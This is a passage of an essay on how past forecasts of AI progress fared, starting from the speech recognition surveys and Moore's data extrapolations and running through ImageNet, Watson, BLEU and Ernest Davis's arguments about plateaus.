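| Accuracy of an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Ten-minute phone chat with a machine, without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the overall median forecast date receded by eighteen years. Respondents put human accuracy 23 years away in 1997, 27 in 2003 and 26 in 2009. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future generally seemed no nearer than before.

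Some of those dates moved because people no longer wanted the product. In 1997 the median respondent expected most telephone airline bookings to be automated by 2007. By 2015 the median was 2032, and 41 percent of respondents said "never". Some pointed out that people found it easier to book on the web. A milestone about what most people do depends on prices, habits and rival products as well as software quality, so the overall median is a poor measure of expected technical progress, and the question about human accuracy is a better one.

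The surveys also included predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written in 1999 that people would create most text by speaking to computers by 2009. In 2003 the median researcher said 2100, and in 2009 more than half said "never". The researchers were right to doubt Kurzweil's date. He had also expected telephones that translate between two speakers in the 2000s, while the researchers predicted 2030 in the 2003 survey and 2040 in the 2009 survey. Microsoft released a translation service for Skype calls in December 2014, later than Kurzweil had predicted but much earlier than the researchers had, even allowing for the service's limited quality.

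The researchers were also wrong about how long their own methods would last. Nearly all recognisers then used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of an unseen sequence of states. In 2003 the median respondent thought that most systems would stop using these models to recognise sounds by 2040, and 41 percent said they never would. In 2009 the median was 2033, and 29 percent said never. Moore found no correlation in 2009 between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

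### How much audio would be enough?

Most groups tried to improve their programs by training them on more recordings. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, asked how much audio a program would need to match a human listener. He used broadcast news experiments by a French group that had trained the same kind of system on different amounts of audio. In one series the error rate was 26.4 percent with 8 hours of training audio, 24.3 percent with 28 hours and 21.0 percent with 140 hours.

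If these error rates are plotted against the logarithm of the hours, they fall close to a straight line:

WER = a − b · log₁₀(hours)

Each tenfold increase in audio therefore removes the same number of percentage points, *b*. When the audio grew from 8 to 140 hours, a factor of 17.5 or 1.24 tenfold steps, the error rate fell by 5.4 points, which is about 4.3 points per step. Removing the remaining 21 points would take another 4.83 steps, or about 9.5 million hours of audio (140 × 10^4.83). Moore estimated 3 to 10 million hours from this set of experiments and 600,000 to 800,000 from a later set by the same group, so the full range is 600,000 to 10 million hours.

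Moore compared this with the speech a person hears, which he estimated at about 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. On these estimates, perfect recognition would take between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening. A ten-year-old understands speech well, but a program trained on 10,000 hours of audio would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong. He concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and that researchers needed methods that would change the slope of the line. *There's No Data Like More Data*, an earlier version from 2001, went further and suggested that the field might be squandering the data it had.

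The calculation depends heavily on which points the line goes through. In the later experiments with human transcripts, the error rate was 33.3 percent with one hour, 20.7 with 33 hours and 18.0 with 123 hours. A line through the first and last points reaches zero at 35,000 hours. A line through the last two reaches it at about 800,000, which matches Moore's upper figure for those experiments. The curve was already flattening, so even the higher estimate may have been too low.

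There was also no good reason to expect the error rate to fall in a straight line all the way to zero, since the same line would then predict negative error rates. Each tenfold increase in audio might instead remove a constant share of the remaining errors, about 17 percent in the first series. The straight line reaches 4 percent, the upper end of the human range on the NIST chart, at roughly 1.1 million hours of audio, while the constant-share curve reaches it at more than 100 billion. Both curves fit the measured range fairly well, so the experiments could not show how much audio a program would need to match people. Moore's argument that more data alone was a poor plan holds under either assumption.

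By 2012 he was also pessimistic about transcribing conversation. Grace reports his claim that progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech appeared to be approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. This was a fair description of results at the time for meetings and the Flemish telephone calls, but it was already out of date for American telephone conversations. Ernest Davis was similarly pessimistic about language software in general.

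### Deep neural networks on Switchboard

The Switchboard recordings are telephone calls between American strangers on a set topic. A standard recogniser of the 2000s divided such a call into short slices of sound. It represented each word as a chain of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and each phoneme as a chain of three states. Each state had a mixture of bell curves that gave the probability of a particular slice occurring in that state. A separate language model estimated which words were likely to follow each other, and the recogniser chose the word sequence with the best combined score.

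Three Microsoft researchers kept most of this design but replaced the bell curves with a neural network, which they trained with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. The network took in a slice of sound and its neighbours and estimated the probability of each of 9,304 states. There were so many states because they also depended on the phonemes before and after, since a "t" sounds different in "tea" and in "tree".

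In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported that the error rate on one set of telephone calls fell by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) gave results for five sets in a short paper with the same title. The first two columns of figures compare systems that were trained on the same 309 hours of calls and went through each recording once.

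| Test recordings | Bell curves | Neural network | Microsoft's best older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls, 2000 test | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Fisher calls, 2003 test | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Switchboard calls, 2003 test | 37.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | – |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | – |

The older system in the last column was trained on 2,000 hours of calls, went through each recording several times and adapted to each speaker. The new network roughly matched its accuracy with less than a sixth of the audio and neither of those extra steps. So in 2011 the network had hardly improved on the best available accuracy, but it was a much simpler system that researchers could go on to improve. It was also the kind of change Moore had asked for. At his rate of 4.3 points per tenfold increase in audio, gaining 8.9 points from data alone would have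 taken about a hundred times as much audio, although his rate came from broadcast news and may not apply to telephone calls.

Researchers had already combined neural networks with hidden Markov models in the early 1990s, but their networks had only one or two hidden layers and did not distinguish phonemes by their neighbours. Many researchers had assumed that a network could not handle thousands of states. Graphics chips now made larger networks practical to train, and Geoffrey Hinton's method of preparing a network one layer at a time made deep ones easier to train. Depth itself improved accuracy, since the error rate was five percentage points higher when Yu and colleagues put the same number of adjustable values into a single hidden layer.

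At the pace of the group that entered the 2007 and 2009 meeting tests, cutting the error rate by one third would have taken about six to thirteen years. Two years later, Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the reduction on Switchboard at over 40 percent and called it arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the field. The trend in speech thus broke more than a year before Hinton's group won the October 2012 image-recognition contest. A forecaster who followed the speech literature could have known about the break when Moore described his floor.

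### Parity with human transcribers

According to Moore's online timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Google and IBM announced error rates of 8 percent on conversational speech in May 2015. In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, predicted parity with people within three years, and in August 2017 he claimed that his company had reached it. Its system got 5.1 percent of words wrong on the Switchboard test from 2000, well below the supposed floor of 20 percent. The first deep network had got 16.1 percent wrong on the same test.

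Whether a 5.1 percent error rate equals human accuracy depends on which measurement of human error it is compared with. The old NIST chart put human error lower, at 2 to 4 percent. But on the same calls, Microsoft had measured professional transcribers at 5.9 percent, and IBM, using a more careful procedure, got 5.1 percent. On a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft measured human error at 11.3 percent and IBM at 6.8 percent. Developers had also worked on the test for seventeen years, and many of its speakers appear in the training recordings.

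If parity on this test counts, the 2009 median forecast of 2035 was eighteen years too late, and even the 1997 median of 2020 was slightly late. However, Moore's question did not specify the kind of speech. The 21 people who answered it in 2021 gave a median date of 2030, so most of them evidently did not count Microsoft's result. Answers from such a small, self-selected group are weak evidence, but later results support the respondents' caution.

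In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a network trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. It uses no hidden Markov models, which the median respondent in 2009 had expected most systems to keep until 2033. The amount of audio was within the range that Moore had calculated would be needed to eliminate errors on broadcast news, but Whisper still got 2.7 percent of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks and 13.8 percent on Switchboard. In meetings, it got 16.9 percent wrong when each speaker wore a headset and 36.4 percent with a single distant microphone. Unlike Microsoft's system, Whisper had not been specially trained for any of these tests, so its higher error rate on Switchboard does not mean that the technology had got worse.

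OpenAI also trained a medium-sized version of the network on different amounts of audio, which comes close to a direct test of Moore's line. The average error rate on English fell from 30.5 percent with 3,400 hours to 14.4 percent with 13,600 and 10.9 percent with 54,500. Increasing the audio another 12.5 times, to 681,000 hours, lowered it only to 9.9 percent. The error rate leveled off well above zero partly because the network's size was fixed and the tests included very noisy recordings. Moore was right that more data would not be enough on its own, but his straight line was too optimistic about the last few percentage points of error. In 2023 OpenAI trained another version on 5 million hours, most of which an earlier Whisper had transcribed, and reported 10 to 20 percent fewer errors than before.

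By 2025 programs transcribed some clear speech more accurately than people did. Canary-Qwen, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in July of that year, got 1.6 percent of words wrong on an audiobook test. Paid transcribers had got 5.8 percent wrong on the same test when the Chinese company Baidu measured them ten years earlier. On headset recordings of meetings, Canary-Qwen's error rate was about 10 percent. Overlapping conversations were still much harder. In October 2025 the organisers of CHiME, a series of contests on difficult recordings, published a test in which several groups chat in one room at once. Baseline systems that used only the sound had word error rates above 100 percent, and adding video of the speakers cut the rate by about half.

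## Image recognition

Vision researchers tested their programs on photographs in which people had marked the objects. Until 2012, the best scores usually rose by a few points a year. In October 2012, a neural network won the largest contest with roughly 40 percent fewer errors than the runner-up.

In a classification task, the program decides whether a photograph contains, say, a cat. In a detection task it must also find each cat and draw a box around it. The organisers accepted a box if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered, so a box of the right size failed if it was a third of its width too far to one side.

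Programs gave a confidence with each answer, and the organisers ranked the answers from most to least confident. Precision is the share of answers down to a given rank that are right, and recall is the share of all the cats that the program has found by then. Average precision combines the two. Suppose that four photographs in a test contain cats, and a program ranks them first, second, fourth and eighth. When it reaches each of them its precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, so

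average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.81

A perfect program would rank all the cats at the top and score 1. Averaging the scores for all object classes gives a single figure for the whole contest.

### PASCAL VOC

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, funded by a European Union research network, set the standard for both tasks from 2005 to 2012. It grew from four object classes to ten and then twenty, according to Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues in their slides *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*. The twenty included buses, sofas, sheep and people. By the end, competitors could train on 11,530 photographs in which annotators had marked 27,450 objects, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2017). The test set was about as large.

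Until 2008 the organisers released entirely new pictures each year, so a score could rise just because the test was easier. From 2009 they kept the old pictures and added new ones. This let Everingham, Eslami and colleagues score every program from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test set in their retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, although the later programs may have had more pictures to train on.

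Grace reproduces the organisers' charts of those scores. Classification improved over the period, but detection progressed slowly in 2011 and some results got worse. On the 2007 classification test pictures, which researchers kept using, the winner in 2007 had a mean average precision of 59.4 percent, and a group in Singapore had reached 70.5 percent by 2011, a gain of less than three points a year.

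Much of the late progress in detection came from combining and adjusting existing systems. This resembles the plateau Ernest Davis described, where great effort brings a small gain. But Everingham and colleagues warned researchers not to read too much into benchmark scores or discard new ideas because of them, since a promising idea may need some years of work before it beats older methods that many groups have tuned.

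### Face recognition

The US government separately tested face recognition programs, which compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Evaluators set each program to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of photographs of different people, then counted how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person. The best programs failed on 79 percent of same-person pairs in 1993, 54 percent in 1997, 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006.

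Those figures come from different sets of photographs, and the 2006 result used sharp pictures taken in good light, so better cameras explain part of the last improvement. Grace notes that US defence spending on biometrics then rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011, but the extra money didn't bring another improvement of that size straight away. In a harder NIST test, which searched a database of millions of faces, the best program missed the right person in 5 percent of searches in 2010 and 4 percent in 2014. By 2018, after developers had switched to deep networks, the figure was 0.2 percent. Extending either the trend up to 2006 or the trend from 2010 to 2014 would have given a wrong forecast for the years that followed.

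The best program's average is also a poor guide to which groups the remaining errors affect. In 2019 NIST found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

### ImageNet and the 2012 result

The ImageNet contest began in 2010 with the same kind of task as PASCAL on a far larger scale. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Competitors had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog, whereas PASCAL had a single "dog" class. The organisers paid online workers to check the pictures, and later found five mistakes when they inspected 1,500 test labels themselves.

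Each picture had only one label, which could make the scoring unfair. If a photograph showed a strawberry and an apple and the label was "strawberry", a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture. Top-5 error is the share of test pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5 percent, and one entry in 2014 had the same score.

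In 2010 a team from the Japanese company NEC and two American universities won with an error of 28.2 percent. Xerox's European laboratory won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Both used the standard method of the time, in which engineers designed formulas to describe small patches of a picture, for example by the direction of the edges in them. The program combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers, and a fairly simple classifier learned which lists belonged to which class.

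In 2012 the best team using that method, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had a rate of 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training images.

Their program was a convolutional network that took in the colour values of the pixels and learned its own descriptions of images. Each unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small filter, a grid of adjustable weights, to a different part of the input (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A filter that comes to respond to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn about edges separately for each position. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated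 shapes. The network had five convolutional layers, then three that combined the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes.

During training, the program compared those probabilities with the correct label, calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusted all the weights slightly. This procedure is called backpropagation. With 60 million weights and only 1.2 million pictures, the network could easily have memorised its training set. The Toronto team made that harder by training the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and switching off a random half of the units in two of the layers at every step. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

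The organisers changed some of the classes between contests, so the fairest comparison uses the 2010 test pictures, whose labels they had released. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2 percent on these pictures, and the best result published since then had been 25.7 percent. Krizhevsky and colleagues got 17.0 percent (the abstract on the conference site gives an earlier figure of 18.9). The changes to the classes therefore do not explain most of the gap in the contest.

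Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits, described the reaction in a 2013 email that Grace quotes. "The entire CV community was stunned", he wrote, and so was Google, which bought the company that Hinton had formed with his students. Yet he called the winning method "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". LeCun thought the difference was an extremely efficient program for graphics chips. It could train a model in about a week on one machine, so the team could spend eight months trying tricks on a large dataset.

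If LeCun was right, the causes of the jump were visible before 2012, but not in the error rates. Graphics chips were getting faster and ImageNet had made a much larger dataset available, and both helped a method that few vision researchers were using. In 2011 a Swiss group's convolutional networks, trained on graphics chips, recognized German traffic signs more accurately than people did. Microsoft had already reported its improvement in speech recognition. A forecaster who knew all this would still have had to guess that the method would work on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs.

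Other teams copied the approach within a year. Most of the 24 teams in 2013 used convolutional networks, and nearly all of the 36 teams did in 2014. The slow period in PASCAL detection also ended. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley trained a similar network on ImageNet and adapted it to PASCAL's detection task. In 2014 they reported a mean average precision of 53.3 percent on the 2012 pictures, a relative improvement of more than 30 percent over the previous best.

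### Extending the line from 2010 and 2011

A forecaster in early 2012 had two winning scores to work with. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from the first to the second, a relative drop of 8.5 percent. The table adds earlier and later results.

| Year | Error if it falls 2.4 points a year | Error if it falls 8.5% a year | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
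| 2011 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 21.0% | 21.6% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 18.6% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 16.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 13.8% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 11.4% | 15.1% | 2.3% |

The Toronto network reached its 2012 result about three years before the straight-line forecast, which put it in 2015. The line's predicted error rate was more than four times the actual rate in 2015 and five times in 2017, when the contest ended. The other curve, in which the error rate falls by the same percentage each year, was even less accurate. The straight line reaches the 2017 winner's accuracy around 2021, and the other curve reaches it around 2038.

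Two results can't show which curve is right, because both curves fit them exactly. They also leave no error from which to estimate how far the next result might fall from the curve. Chance in the choice of test pictures could move a score by only about half a point either way. Differences between the contests were a larger problem. Russakovsky and colleagues changed 321 of the 1,000 classes between 2010 and 2011, and the number of teams fell from eleven to four.

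Another reasonable choice of data gives a very different forecast. The Xerox team entered both years and cut its error from 33.6 to 25.8 percent. A straight line through those scores falls below zero in 2015. In 2012 the team's error was 27.1 percent, no doubt partly because the organisers had replaced 90 classes with breeds of dog. If the Toronto team had not entered, the winning error rates for the three years would have been 28.2, 25.8 and 26.2 percent, and a careful forecaster might well have concluded that progress had reached a plateau.

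The most accurate forecast would also have come from two data points. The winning error fell by 36 percent between 2011 and 2012. Extending that rate at the end of 2012 would have given forecasts of 4.2 percent for 2015 and 1.7 percent for 2017, both close to the actual results. But no one could have known from the scores that the error would keep falling that fast. It did because researchers found ways to train much deeper networks, from eight layers in 2012 to 152 in 2015, and had rapidly growing amounts of computing power to train them.

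### The comparison with people

The 5.1 percent often given as the human error rate on ImageNet comes from one annotator. It would mean that programs overtook people in 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues had the annotator practise on 500 pictures and then label 1,500 from the test set, choosing from a list of all 1,000 classes. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0 percent wrong on a smaller sample. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

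The first annotator and GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made different mistakes. Over a third of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar categories, such as two breeds of dog, compared with only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of the annotator's, involved objects that appeared small or thin, such as a quill in someone's hand. A low top-5 error therefore depended a good deal on telling apart 120 breeds of dog, which most people do poorly.

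High scores on this test also didn't carry over fully to new pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy with a single guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but programs that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. The team concluded that the drop came from the programs' difficulty with slightly harder pictures, not from years of work on the same test pictures.

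### Karpathy's photograph

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, sorted 400 tiny photographs into ten classes by hand and described the exercise in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (Karpathy, 2011). He got about 94 percent right, while the best program of the time got about 80 percent. He guessed that programs would struggle to go above 80 percent but might reach 85 to 90. In 2015 he added a note calling this guess "way off", since the best result was by then 95 percent.

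His other forecast was much broader. On 22 October 2012, days after the ImageNet result, he published *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), an essay about a single photograph. It shows President Barack Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, weighing himself in a Texas locker room in 2010 (Eversberg, 2024). Behind him, Obama has put his toe on the scale, and the people around them are laughing.

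Karpathy listed what a viewer must work out to get the joke. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. Nicholson is standing on a scale, although it covers only a few white pixels. Obama is pressing his foot on it, so it will show too high a weight. Nicholson can't see this, and people tend to be sensitive about their weight. The others are laughing because they expect him to be confused in a moment. The scene is funnier because a president is doing this.

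Contests such as PASCAL and ImageNet tested almost none of this. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He doubted the argument that a good learning algorithm and far more images, video and perhaps text would be enough. He thought researchers lacked the right kind of training data and that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

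In March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a language model that could also take in pictures. In one published example, it explained why it is funny to see a phone with a large, outdated monitor plug in its charging port. OpenAI picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeded, but it does show that a program without a body could explain a visual joke ten and a half years after Karpathy's essay. The approach was also fairly close to the one he had doubted, with much of the model's knowledge of what people do and find odd coming from vast amounts of text. He was right that better recognition of objects would not be enough. But his essay gave no date, and readers can disagree about whether a decade counts as "very, very far". His own photograph is no longer a good test, because the models' training text probably includes his explanation of it.

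Karpathy has remained cautious about AI in general. In October 2025, he said that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult and that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away, according to the notes *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025).

Models of 2025 and 2026 can usually describe an everyday scene and say what the people in it are doing, but they make more mistakes when the answer depends on fine detail. In May 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Leading models counted correctly only 17 percent of the time, and often gave the number that was correct for the original image. Obama's toe is a similarly small and unexpected detail. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks released in September 2025, the best model got 13 percent right and people got 89 percent.

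Newer models do better on some of these tasks, but the gap had not closed by the start of 2026. BabyVision, published that January, is a set of 388 puzzles that require very little language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line or finding the shape that differs. Adults averaged 94 percent, and the best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored just under 50 percent.

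## Question answering and language understanding

In May 2012, a few months before Karpathy wrote about his photograph, Ernest Davis of New York University similarly argued that programs could not properly understand text until they could reason about the everyday world, and that researchers had made very little progress on this. Yet in February 2011, IBM's program Watson had beaten two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* with hardly any such reasoning.

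Language researchers had no single measure of understanding. They scored programs on separate tasks, such as answering factual questions, translating news articles or working out what a pronoun refers to.

### Watson

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue and press a button if they think they know the answer. A right answer earns money and a wrong one loses it, so they must judge quickly whether an answer is worth the risk. IBM therefore tracked the share of clues its program attempted and its precision, the share of those attempts that were right.

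Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, studied nearly 2,000 past games of *Jeopardy!* to measure the human performance their system had to match. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent on average and got 92 percent of those right.

IBM already had a question-answering program that ranked among the best in NIST's contests. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13 percent of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues right. Even on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it got only 47 percent right. A team of about twenty then spent four years on a replacement. The last row of the table comes from *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013), which reports a test of the full system on 3,508 clues it had never seen.

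| Date | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 (older program) | 100% | 13% |
| September 2008 | 100% | above 50% |
| End of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Finished system | 100% | 71.1% |

When the system attempted every clue, its precision rose by at least 37 percentage points in the first 21 months and by at most 21 points in the next two years or so. The team wrote in 2010 that progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues. But the team removed roughly two fifths of the remaining errors in each period, so progress slowed little on a logarithmic scale.

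The program answered a clue in five steps:

1. It analysed the clue to find what kind of answer was wanted. A sample of 20,000 clues contained about 2,500 kinds, so the team could not build a database for each.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250.
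3. A quick check reduced the list to about 100.
4. It searched again with each candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores into a confidence for each. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers.

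One clue asked who "was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", which made both men candidates. One scorer counted the words shared by the clue and the sentence, and gave both men the same score. Another compared the grammar and scored Nixon higher, because he is the object of "pardoned". For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A check of dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

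Brown and colleagues also found that without any scorers, the system still got 50.0 percent of clues right, using only the information from the first search. Removing any single scorer changed the result by less than one percentage point. Watson's success therefore did not depend on one new idea that others could have applied to a different problem. IBM also used 2,880 processor cores to answer each clue in about three seconds, because a single core took about two hours.

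In the televised match of February 2011, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Brad Rutter $21,600. Watson's best-known mistake came on a final clue in the category "U.S. Cities", about a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. Watson answered "Toronto". *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports that its confidence in that answer was 14 percent, against 11 percent for Chicago, the right answer. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue with such low confidence, but every contestant must answer the final one. The team had earlier tried strict rules about categories and found that they hurt performance. For example, when it required every answer about months to be one of the usual twelve, the program could no longer answer "Ramadan".

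### IBM's plans for medicine

The day after Watson's victory, IBM ran an advertisement about applying it to health care, finance, law and academia (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). That same week, IBM and the speech software company Nuance announced that they expected to sell their first medical products in 18 to 24 months (IBM, 2011). Under the plan described in Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*, a doctor would ask Watson about a patient's diagnosis, and it would search the medical literature and earlier cases, then give an answer, perhaps with a confidence score.

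IBM had some evidence that its method would work elsewhere. In 2008 the team tried the system on questions from the NIST contest, and it got about 35 percent right. A few weeks of adaptation raised this to more than 60 percent. But these were also short factual questions with written answers to find. The first medical trial used questions of the same kind. Slides from Ferrucci (2010), also titled *Building Watson*, describe running the unmodified quiz system on 188 diagnosis questions from a doctors' competition, including one about the name of the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. The slides list working from a patient's entire medical record as a later step.

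IBM roughly kept to its schedule. IBM and the insurer WellPoint introduced the first commercial Watson products in February 2013, according to *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering. But the products did not do what IBM had described. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that after nearly six years of development, the cancer product's recommendations came entirely from doctors' instructions on how to treat particular kinds of patients. By then, the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas had abandoned its own Watson project after spending about $62 million.

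Strickland (2019) reported in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* that Watson often struggled to understand medical text. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, told her that AI systems in general missed ambiguities and subtle clues that a doctor would notice. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

Language models have since done much better on written medical cases, but that still doesn't guarantee they help people. In a study with 1,298 British participants, published as a preprint in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested three models on descriptions of common medical problems. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people who consulted them did so in less than 34.5 percent. Those people did no better than a control group that used whatever sources they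 liked, partly because they often gave the models incomplete information.

### BLEU and machine translation

A question usually has one right answer, but a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score called BLEU, which measures how closely a program's translation matches one by a professional. It counts the shares of single words, word pairs, three-word runs and four-word runs in the program's version that also occur in the professional's. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

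BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A program could inflate the shares by translating only the easy words, so *B* penalises short output. *B* is 1 if the program's version is at least as long as the professional's, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where *r* is the number of words in the professional's version and *c* is the number in the program's.

Suppose the professional wrote "the minister will meet the press on Monday". One program changes "meet" to "see", which is acceptable. Another inserts "not" before "meet" and reverses the meaning.

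| Matching runs | "will see the press" | "will not meet the press" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 7 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| Two words | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| Three words | 3 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Four words | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The wrong translation gets the higher score. In practice, researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, often with several professional translations of each sentence, so errors like this partly cancel out. The score is not the percentage of sentences translated correctly, and even a good human translator scores well below 1.

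BLEU scores for machine translation rose slowly in the late 2000s. Grace reports that most groups that entered NIST's translation tests in both 2008 and 2009 improved. Davis told Grace's source about an interview with a researcher whose system had scored about 0.37 when competing systems scored 0.35. Davis was unimpressed until his colleague Ralph Grishman, an expert in the field, explained that a gain of 0.02 was really hard to achieve.

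Neural networks then brought larger gains. On a standard English–French test, the best older system had a BLEU score of 0.370 in 2014, and the transformer reached 0.418 in 2017. The transformer was a single network trained on pairs of sentences, whereas the older system combined several separately built parts. Google moved its translation service to an earlier kind of neural network in 2016 and reported that human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors on a set of simple sentences. "Stop Using BLEU", the 2022 report on an annual comparison of translation measures, found that newer measures agreed better with human judges than BLEU did.

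### Davis's argument

Slow gains of this kind were part of the evidence in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis, 2013). The version dated October 2013 collected results from leading conferences of 2010 and 2011. One program searched for photographs matching simple phrases. When the researchers set it to find half of the relevant pictures, about 85 percent of its results for "person riding bicycle" were right, compared with fewer than 5 percent for "person lying on sofa".

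In his email in Grace's report, he wrote that once a task reached its plateau, raising accuracy from 60 to 62 percent took months of work, half a dozen new techniques and immense computing power. He attributed this to a four-stage pattern of easy early gains and diminishing returns. For example, a program can interpret ambiguous words by always choosing the most common meaning, and then improve by checking which words usually occur together. More data and statistical tuning improve accuracy somewhat further, and after that researchers can only push harder on the same methods.

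Davis's main example was information extraction, which means pulling facts such as the place and size of an earthquake out of news stories. In 1979 FRUMP, a program that one doctoral student had written without statistical methods, got about 40 percent of the facts right. Some 35 years later, the best systems scored in the mid-60s. Davis called the two numbers "incomparable". FRUMP was only a demonstration, and he did not claim that it would have scored 40 percent on a modern test, so the figures do not show how large the improvement was. He would therefore have rejected extending a straight line through them, which would reach 100 percent around 2060.

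The pattern explains why progress slows but not why it should stop below human ability. For that, Davis relied on the lack of real-world reasoning. He asked whether a solar eclipse ever comes the day after a lunar eclipse. It never does, because a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse needs a new moon, about two weeks apart. Wolfram Alpha, a website that calculates answers from a large store of data and formulas, could give the distance between Jupiter and Mars on a day in 1604 but could not answer this. Davis presumed that its programmers could easily have added some of his other astronomy questions, such as when the sun next rises over a particular crater on the moon. The eclipse question was harder because it concerns all times rather than one given time. He thought that extending the program to a reasonable range of such questions was probably impossible in practice.

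Programs had more trouble with everyday questions, even though people found them easier. According to Davis, no program could answer questions like these: If someone pours milk from a bottle into a pitcher and the pitcher overflows, which container is bigger? If bleach may have got into a glass of milk, is it safe to drink the milk as long as you are careful not to swallow the bleach?

He concluded that language software succeeded only where it could work with single words and short phrases. He included Watson, because it looked for sentences that fit the form of the question, and he did not expect its techniques to extend to understanding text more broadly. His description of Watson understates the contribution of the scorers, which added 21 points to its accuracy, but IBM's experience in medicine supports his prediction.

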